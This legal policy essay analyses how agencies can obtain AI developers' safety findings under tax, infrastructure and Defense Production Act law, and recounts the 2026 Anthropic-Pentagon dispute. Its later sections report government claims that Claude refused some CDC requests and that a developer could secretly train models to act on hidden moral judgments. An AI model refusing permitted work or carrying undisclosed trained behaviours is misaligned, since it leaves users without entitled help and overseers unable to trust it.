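Congress made tax returns confidential in 1976, after the Nixon White House had tried to use tax records against people on its "enemies list". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may disclose them only under listed exceptions. One exception covers non-tax criminal investigations. The investigating agency must request the information in writing, giving the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the law under which it is investigating, and the reason it needs the information. The recipients must be "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, and may use the information only for that investigation.

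On April 7, 2025, the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security signed a memorandum on sharing taxpayers' addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Under the IRS's own manual at the time, requests for addresses alone were invalid. But ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS handed over 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). The IRS found about 90 percent of these by matching names and taxpayer numbers. It did not check the address that ICE was supposed to supply, and it accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field. Some entries read "Unknown Address". A single ICE employee received all the results.

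Groups representing immigrants and taxpayers sued, and the courts ruled differently depending on what the groups challenged. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the memorandum. Edwards (2026) wrote for the court in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* that the statute allows the IRS to disclose an address alone in response to a valid request, and that the IRS's long-standing view to the contrary did not change the statute's meaning. The court also held that the memorandum could not be challenged in this way because it was a nonbinding policy statement.

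But in November 2025 a trial judge ordered the IRS to stop sharing taxpayer information with immigration authorities, and another panel of the same appeals court upheld the order on September 8, 2026. In practice, the IRS had not required a real address or limited disclosure to people working directly on each case. Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that when the government complained that the order hindered law enforcement, Judge Cornelia Pillard answered that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". The court also warned that officials who wilfully break the statute face "steep civil and criminal consequences", according to FedScoop.

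An order against the IRS could not get back the addresses that ICE already had, so in February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts forbade ICE and its parent department to view, copy or use them. The government appealed. At a hearing in October, the appeals judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception would let it seek almost anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

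The tax statute protected information much better than the Bureau of Mines' pledge did, because it gave judges specific conditions to check and let them stop the sharing instead of awarding money years later. But the IRS had disclosed more than 47,000 addresses before anyone stopped it, and the groups could sue early only because newspapers had reported the plan. Newspapers would probably not learn of a classified transfer from a testing body to the NSA. The February ruling also shows the risk of relying on an agency's habits. The IRS had refused address-only requests for years, but judges gave that practice almost no weight when they interpreted the statute themselves.

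### A statute that limits use

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 is a closer model for safety findings, because Congress wrote it for companies that volunteer information about their weaknesses. A company sends the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids or communications networks, and attaches a short statement claiming protection. The department checks these submissions and marks them as "protected critical infrastructure information".

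No federal official may then use or disclose the information for a purpose outside the Act without the company's written consent. This applies to officials in every agency, including agencies that never dealt with the company. The public cannot get the information through a freedom of information request, and nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit if the company submitted it in good faith. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year.

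The Act still has large gaps. Officials may use the information to investigate or prosecute a crime, and may give it to Congress. The criminal penalty is for unauthorised disclosure, so an official who misuses the information without disclosing it may escape punishment. A company cannot sue to enforce the Act. The government may also use the same facts if it learns them independently, which is easy if they concern a software flaw that other researchers can find. The Act protects what companies submit to Homeland Security, but the government's AI testing body is part of the Commerce Department.

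Congress could give AI developers similar protection in a new law. By December 4, 2026, members had made three major proposals on the most capable AI models, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn far more than developers now choose to report.

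Executive Order 12333 applies to the Commerce Department, so the Director of National Intelligence could ask for a new regulator's findings unless the final law excluded them. A clause that only required the regulator to keep findings confidential might not help, because another agency could lawfully receive them and then use them as it liked. A developer would want the law to limit every agency that receives the findings to a list of permitted uses. It would also want a right to sue, which the 2002 Act does not give.

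### The router report moves on

Even if the testing body has signed a memorandum promising to use the router report "for defensive use only", the NSA would probably get the steps if it asked for them. The testing body can object, and the commerce secretary may support it. But if the Director of National Intelligence invokes Executive Order 12333, the testing body needs a law or a presidential decision on its side, not just a memorandum. The Trade Secrets Act is unlikely to help, since it allows disclosures that the law authorises.

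The government also has a regular procedure for such flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the White House published in 2017. Agencies submit newly discovered flaws to a board, which decides whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret for intelligence or police work. The Commerce Department and the NSA have seats on the board, but the developer does not. The developer can make the board's decision less important by warning the router's manufacturer before sending the report, because the flaw is much less useful to a spy once customers have installed a fix.

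The Privacy Act of 1974 gives the user logs some protection by limiting what agencies may disclose about citizens and permanent residents, but it covers only records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier. If the testers file the logs by type of attack, the Act may not cover them. Even if it does, an agency may hand over records for law enforcement when the head of another agency asks in writing. Sending the report to Homeland Security under the 2002 Act would not keep the logs from the police either, because that Act has an exception for criminal investigations. The developer would protect the dozen customers better by deleting their account details before it sends anything.

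## What can the Defense Production Act force an AI developer to do?

A developer can keep its safety findings from other agencies by not sending them to a testing body, unless a law requires it to hand them over. The Defense Production Act is the broadest American law for making companies supply what the government wants. Officials could almost certainly use it to make a developer fill government orders before those of other customers, and probably to obtain a safety report. They have a serious but untested argument for obtaining a model without the developer's usage policy, and a much weaker one for ordering a developer to retrain a model.

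Congress let four of the 1950 Act's seven titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. One of the four had allowed the government to requisition property, so the Act no longer expressly authorizes officials to seize a developer's servers or model weights. Title III, which survives, authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies for companies that expand production. The powers to compel are in the other two surviving titles, I and VII.

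### Priority, acceptance and allocation

*Priority in contracts and orders*, the first section of Title I in the U.S. Code, lets the president require companies to perform contracts ahead of any others if he considers them "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To ensure that priority, he can require any company he finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it. A separate allocation power lets him direct how suppliers distribute materials, services and facilities, "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991. The older wording might not have covered models like Claude, which customers mostly use as a service over the internet.

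Presidents have delegated most of this authority. Under Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603 of 2012, the commerce secretary handles the goods and services that no other department covers, including AI. The Commerce Department lets the Pentagon place rated orders.

A rated order resembles an ordinary purchase order, with a delivery date and an authorised signature, but it also carries a rating, either DO or DX, and a statement that the supplier must follow the priority rules. The supplier fills DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated orders. It must put the same rating on whatever it buys to fill the order, so a developer that needed extra computing power would pass the rating on to its cloud provider. Rozenshtein notes that the military regularly uses rated orders, including for software and IT services.

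Allocation is much rarer. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Baker, the former military judge, found that officials have barely used it since, and described its broad wording as "the sort ... executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The Commerce Department's rules treat allocation as a fallback for when rated orders cannot meet defence needs or would badly disrupt the economy. A developer with plenty of capacity could cite that policy to oppose an allocation order. The department could change the policy, but the Act directs it to make such rules through public notice and comment.

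Under subsection (b) of the same section, a president who wants to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without causing real hardship in that market. Donald Trump made such a finding in March 2020 for ventilators and protective equipment, before his health secretary began controlling who got them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition on any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controlling general distribution in the civilian market.

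An order telling one developer to serve the Pentagon does not control general distribution, so the president would not have to find that AI models are scarce. Even an order rationing chatbot access across the country might not require that finding, because subsection (b) mentions only materials. Congress did not change that wording when it added services to the allocation power in 1991.

### Reports and records

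Section 705, in Title VII of the Act, lets the president demand information. It appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The president can require companies to write reports and keep records. He can also inspect their books, premises and property, and question people under oath. He can use these powers only as necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. Since 2003, the permitted purposes have expressly included studying whether American industry can support the national defence.

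Before starting an inquiry, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply. The court can then punish further refusal as contempt.

In October 2023, Joe Biden used this power for AI in Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 applied to companies training the largest models, initially those that took more than 10^26 computing operations. The companies had to report their training activities, their red-team results, who held the model weights and how they protected them. They did not have to hand over the weights. Republicans called this "overreach", although Rozenshtein considers it far more modest than using Title I. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had decided whether section 705 supported it.

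Under Section 705, if a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose its information unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks this rule risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. However, Executive Order 13603 delegates most Title VII powers to the heads of agencies, so the head of the agency that demanded the report may well be the one who lifts the confidentiality.

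The rule also restricts only disclosure, so the agency that obtains a report can use it for any lawful purpose. It is uncertain whether giving the report to another agency counts as disclosure. Until 1992, a second paragraph of section 705 covered information collected by a Korean War price-control office and banned its disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency". A government lawyer could argue that the surviving paragraph allows sharing within government because it lacks those words. The developer could answer that "disclosed" is broad enough to cover such sharing without them, and that Congress deleted the old paragraph only because the price-control office had closed long before.

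### Grounds for rejecting an order

Under federal regulations (15 C.F.R. 700.13), a company must accept a rated order unless a listed exception applies. It may not charge the government more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable ordinary order. If it cannot deliver by the requested date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet.

A company may reject an order if the buyer refuses its regular terms, if the company does not supply the item, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has not sold it in the past two years. A developer could use the last ground to withhold a model that only its own researchers use. This would be harder if it had already given outside partners access, since the government could describe that access as filling orders.

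The Commerce Department can override all these optional grounds, and a company that relies on them must not discriminate among customers. If a developer has relaxed its usage policy for some buyers, the government could argue that the policy is not one of its regular terms.

### Penalties and liability

A company or person who wilfully disobeys a Title I order or a section 705 demand can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A large AI company could easily pay the fine, so the more serious threat is prison for its executives. Instead of prosecuting, the government can ask a judge for an injunction. The Act directs the court to grant an order if the government shows that a company has broken the Act or is about to. A company that still refuses risks being held in contempt.

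Under section 707, the law firm Haynes Boone explains, nobody can hold a company liable for damages or penalties that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule or order under the Act. This holds even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a rated order forced the developer to delay a hospital's requests, the hospital could not recover damages from the developer. Section 707 could also defeat a claim by the dozen customers in the router example if a section 705 demand made the developer hand over their conversations in breach of its privacy policy.

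Section 707's liability shield does not oblige the government to pay a company's legal costs or settlements. During the Vietnam War the government had chemical companies make Agent Orange, a herbicide that veterans later blamed for illnesses. The companies settled the veterans' claims for $180 million, and two of them asked the government to reimburse their shares, arguing, among other things, that section 707 implied a promise to do so. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996) the Supreme Court disagreed, because giving a company a defence in court does not imply a promise to reimburse it for a settlement. A developer that supplied a model for weapons under protest could likewise be left to pay its own settlement if people sued it over the results.

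### A safety report

Suppose the Commerce Department sends every large AI developer a compulsory survey asking for every test from the past year in which a model wrote working attack code. The developer that found the router flaw has such a test in its files. The government would argue that it needs to know what American models can do to judge whether the industry can support national defence, an argument close to the wording Congress added in 2003. The Act's definition of national defence also includes protecting critical infrastructure, which plausibly covers dealing with a flaw in a common make of office router. Biden's order is also a precedent, though only a political one.

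The developer's best reply is that section 705 exists to support the rest of the Act, so an agency may use it to find out whether industry can make enough of something, but not to supervise AI safety in general. The developer could add that a study of the industry's capabilities has an end, whereas a duty to report every dangerous result as it appears is permanent regulation. If the government's own testing body already had the findings, the developer could also argue that the survey was unnecessary.

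The government would probably win if it asked for existing results within a clear scope. It would have more trouble justifying a demand for the exact prompts and attack code, which add little to a study of industrial capacity, and even more trouble justifying a demand for customers' conversations. A First Amendment objection to the survey looks weak because courts are much more willing to let the government compel statements of fact about a product than statements of opinion. The power is limited in practice because a duty to report test results doesn't require a developer to run tests. A developer that wanted less to report could test less, and both it and the government would then know less about the model.

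The cover line "for defensive use only" would give little protection to a report handed over under section 705, because the government would not have agreed to that condition. The developer would do better to request confidential treatment when it submits the report, because that request makes the criminal penalty for disclosure apply.

### First place in the queue

The government's position is strongest when it wants the same model as other customers, on the same terms, but sooner. Rozenshtein regards this authority as well established. A developer can object that the order is defective or that it cannot meet the delivery date, but it would struggle to argue that Congress did not intend the Act to give military orders priority.

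A priority order alone does not remove the purpose limit. If the developer's regular terms prohibit offensive hacking, that prohibition also applies to the rated order. The ban on giving the government worse terms than other customers does not require the developer to waive it. The burden falls mainly on the other customers. Because the developer's chips are limited, a large enough order could slow its commercial service or delay the training of its next model.

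### The model without its usage policy

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, probably over the terms on which the Pentagon could use Claude. The legal question is whether a model without its usage policy is the same product on different terms or a new product that the developer has never offered.

The government would point out that removing a contract clause does not change the model's weights. If the developer relied on its regular terms of sale to reject the order, the Commerce Department could direct it to accept. The government could also use the allocation power and argue that the phrase "upon such conditions" lets the president set the terms on which a company supplies a service, including that no usage policy applies. It would add that Congress deliberately used broad words in a law about directing the economy.

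The statute's text gives a developer a decent answer. It grants the power to make companies accept contracts "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that the power exists to put the government first in line, not to let it rewrite the seller's terms. The developer could also argue that "conditions" has a narrower meaning. When the government rations copper, it might naturally let a factory have some on condition that it makes shells. That condition binds the recipient of the copper, whereas the Pentagon would be using the word to free itself from a condition.

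The major questions doctrine would help the developer. Courts applying it expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. If "conditions" means any term, a president could use the Act to rewrite the contracts of almost any American company, and a court might doubt that Congress intended this. The government's reply is that the doctrine targets agencies that claim great powers under obscure provisions, while the Act openly gives the president power to compel companies.

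The First Amendment is less promising as a defense here. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that cut federal funding to universities whose law schools gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. The Court reasoned that a school that hosts recruiters is not endorsing what they say. The government would argue that a developer does not endorse a military operation by selling the Pentagon a model.

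Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side's case is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. That seems a fair reading of the text, but judges have interpreted this part of the Act so rarely that a developer would have a real chance of winning.

Rozenshtein, citing Bullock, expects a developer to comply with an order under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order. Once the developer drops the policy, the military can use the model for the disputed purpose the same day, and a later victory in court cannot undo that use. The government might gain less than it expects, though, because deleting a contract clause does not change how the model behaves. A model trained to refuse certain tasks may go on refusing them.

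### A retrained model

An order to train those refusals out of a model would require the developer to make something. To support such an order, the government could cite the Act's definition of services, which includes the "development" of a critical technology item. It could also cite the practice of agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, which, according to Baker, have taken the view that the Act can force companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make.

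Baker himself does not think the text goes that far. If Congress had wanted companies to make products they do not ordinarily supply, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce Department's rules support his reading, because they normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. The major questions doctrine also applies more strongly here, since the government would be claiming a power to redesign a product and not just to buy it.

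The nearest precedents are the cases over locked iPhones, which the government brought under the All Writs Act of 1789. That law lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other work. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI could not unlock the husband's work phone. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode as often as it liked without the phone erasing its data. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It asked the judge to withdraw the order, arguing that the Act gave her no such power and that the First Amendment protected it from being forced to write code it found objectionable. The government dropped the case in March, after someone else opened the phone.

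Meanwhile, a magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request in a drug case. The phone ran older software, and Apple already had a way to extract some of the data. The judge still ruled for Apple, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government appealed, but dropped its request when it obtained the passcode. No appeals court resolved the conflict between this ruling and the other magistrate judge's order that Apple help.

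These cases are of limited help to a developer. The All Writs Act fills gaps in the courts' powers and does not mention compelling companies to produce anything, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would have a stronger legal case against an AI developer than the FBI had against Apple. He still thinks judges might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product. Retraining a large model might also need far more staff and computing power than the few weeks of programming demanded of Apple, and could produce a model that behaves badly in unintended ways.

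The First Amendment argument is stronger against an order to retrain a model than against an order to change contract terms. Anthropic could argue that its choices about what Claude will and will not say are editorial, like a newspaper's, and that an order to reverse them would force the company to express values it rejects. No court has settled whether this argument is correct. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. A government lawyer would answer that a model writing attack code in a classified system is a tool, and that nobody would take its output for the company's opinion.

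The priority power in Title I excludes contracts of employment, so the president cannot use it to make a particular engineer work on the retraining. The company would still have to obey a valid order, but it would depend on staff who could resign.

### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count. Those provisions lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025. A stopgap funding law then revived them until January 30, 2026, and the annual defence act extended them to September 30, 2026.

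Another stopgap bill moved the Act's expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a bill text dated August 2. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law on September 2. The Act will lapse after December 11 unless Congress acts again.

This explains how Trump could invoke the Act on October 22, three weeks after the earlier expiry date. He used it to spend $150 million on increasing petrol and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026). He had formally determined that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defence (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). The announcement was about paying companies to produce more, so it did not test the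 powers that a developer has reason to fear.

Some duties under the Act would continue after a lapse. The sunset clause, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4564*, exempts several sections, and other provisions keep some obligations in force.

| Part of the Act | Effect of a lapse |
|---|---|
| Title I orders | The president cannot issue new ones, but a lapse does not affect the carrying out of contracts already made under the Act |
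| Section 705 demands | Uncertain |
| Section 707 liability shield | None, because it has no expiry date |
| Prosecutions for earlier violations | None |
| Allocation to increase energy supplies | None, under a separate law of 1975 |

Section 705 might outlast the rest of the Act, because its first sentence entitles the president to information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". The government could argue that this lets it keep demanding reports until late 2028. A developer could reply that the sunset clause lists the sections that survive and omits section 705. A developer would be safest treating a demand that arrives just after a lapse as valid until a judge rules otherwise. Waiting for the Act to expire is a poor strategy in any case, because Congress revived it after both recent lapses.

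### How H.R. 7688 would change Title I

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) (H.R. 7688) would renew the Act for longer, until September 30, 2031. Members of both parties introduced the bill in February 2026. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June the House bill's sponsor, Warren Davidson of Ohio, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

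Under the bill as introduced, the president could control the general distribution of a material among civilians only for a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Those controls could last no more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days. The bill puts the emergency condition in subsection (b), next to the scarcity test, so the president could still send a rated order to a single AI developer without declaring an emergency. The Congressional Research Service reports the condition more broadly, as a limit on any use of Title I.

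Another change in the introduced text would help developers a little by striking "or appropriate" from the main Title I power. The president would then have to consider an order necessary for national defence, not merely appropriate. Judges would probably still defer to him on necessity, but a developer could at least ask why the Pentagon needed its model when a competitor was willing to sell one without the disputed limits.

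The bill would also raise the maximum fine for defying a Title I order from $10,000 to $100,000. It would let agencies "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. Regulations set the grounds for rejecting a rated order, so an agency might use this power to remove the protection for a developer's regular terms of sale. The Commerce Department can already override those grounds by directing a company to accept an order, but the bill could let officials waive them for a whole class of AI purchases.

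## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but never did. When the company refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude, the Trump administration told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and labeled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the next day. Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon began removing Claude. Two federal courts have since ruled on the administration's actions against Anthropic, reaching opposite results under different statutes.

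### Two limits that depended on trust

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Officials spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. The company's two-year agreement with the Pentagon followed in July 2025.

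Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that pick and attack targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and had to trust the Pentagon to honor them. The Pentagon or a contractor ran the finished model that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could not see what officers typed into it. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

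### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but not the two above. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

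Amodei refused partly because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A clause permitting any lawful use could not meet the surveillance objection, because Anthropic was worried about what the law already allowed. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

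He also argued in public. In January he published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he gave The New York Times an interview. Newspapers began to report on the negotiations.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them, and that no vendor would hold a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats the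 same day.

Amodei answered publicly on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The bans

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He called the company "radical left" and "woke". He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out the technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help them do so.

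Hegseth posted his own order on X a little over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have threatened Anthropic's survival. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google, whose computers run Anthropic's models, are both large Pentagon contractors.

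Within hours, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, the government's personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff exchanged instructions to cancel everything with the company. The Treasury followed on March 2.

The formal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, signed a four-page risk memo on March 2. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

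Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that American strikes on Iran relied on Anthropic's technology hours after Trump announced the ban.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work on February 28. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, but said it too had red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It claimed that the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

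Anthropic's and OpenAI's red lines look similar on paper, but Anthropic's applied to lawful uses as well as unlawful ones. From the published extracts, Endrias and Rozenshtein think OpenAI's may be little more than a promise to follow laws and Pentagon policies that the government can change. Even if the contract holds the Pentagon to those laws as they stood in early 2026, as OpenAI maintains, the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for any surveillance that was legal then, except where the later amendment prohibits it or OpenAI's own software blocks it.

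Whether OpenAI's limits are as strict as Anthropic's matters legally. If they are, the government punished Anthropic for terms it accepted from a competitor. If OpenAI's are weaker, the government can say it treated the two companies differently because only Anthropic's limits obstructed lawful orders.

### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth's determination relied on two statutes. The only publicly reported use of either before 2026 was a September 2025 intelligence community order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of no case in which officials had designated an American company.

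Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared foreign powers could tamper with the technology the Pentagon bought on a global market. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. National security systems include those used in intelligence, military command and weapons. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

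The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress had the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in mind, but it defined supply chain risk broadly enough to include the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
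|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | The head of any federal agency, for that agency's purchases |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Products | Technology for national security systems | Information technology more widely |
| Notice to the supplier | None required | 30 days to respond, or notice afterwards in urgent cases |
| Milder measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |
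| Court | An ordinary federal court, unless officials keep the reasons secret on security grounds | The federal appeals court in Washington |

Both statutes let officials refuse to buy from a supplier and tell contractors not to use it as a subcontractor on the work concerned. Neither gives a defense secretary power over what contractors buy for their other business. Section 3252 does not apply to other agencies. The 2018 Act can support a government-wide ban, but according to Endrias and Rozenshtein, this requires matching orders from the homeland security secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

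In court, the Justice Department described a far narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. Its lawyers said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under the section 3252 designation, a contractor with a general license could even use Claude to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not its formal subcontractor.

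### The case for the Pentagon

An army that plans around a tool has to know that the tool will work when needed. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation unlawful, accepted that a vendor that can restrict uses during an operation creates a "single point of failure", whatever its intentions. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to a red line if the Pentagon called them at the time. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but for an officer with a missile on the way, a weapon that requires a call to a software company has a serious defect.

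The Pentagon also worried about what Anthropic might build into later models. Nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will refuse, and testing can miss refusals that appear only in unusual situations. Government lawyers argued that a company with strong moral views about war might train a future Claude to act on them without telling anyone. They noted that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and that an Anthropic executive had later asked a defense software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation.

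Another argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but not Amodei. Joel Thayer, who filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on.

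These are good reasons to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract. But they do less to justify a ban that extended to other agencies and private business. The Pentagon's best answer is that letting the contract lapse would have left Claude inside products that other contractors supply. However, Michael did not mention that problem in his memo, and ordinary procurement rules provide ways to exclude subcontractors.

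Critics also thought it absurd to call Claude both essential enough to seize and too dangerous to keep. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the more the military depends on a product, the more harm its supplier can do by withdrawing it. The six-month phase-out does not fit well with a fear of sabotage, since the Pentagon kept relying on Anthropic during that time.

### The California ruling

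Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. It challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott before Judge Lin in San Francisco. She suspended all three on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for the company on nearly every claim.

Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

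Justice Department lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms in silence. Lin was not persuaded. The two restrictions had been in place for two years while officials cleared the company for secret work and praised its product. Nothing in the record showed anyone raising a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Hegseth complained in his post of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in his memo that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was among the reasons its risk had grown.

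Lin also relied on the timing of the bans, which came a day after Amodei's public statement. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hegseth had set the deadline and named the penalty two days before the statement. The wording of the posts and the memo is much harder for the government to explain.

Lin held that section 3252 is about covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and that a supplier that openly, even stubbornly, insists on a contract term is not an "adversary" under the statute. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He asserted that no milder measure was available, but nothing showed that he had considered one, and his notices to Congress did not discuss any. Michael had written the risk assessment, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

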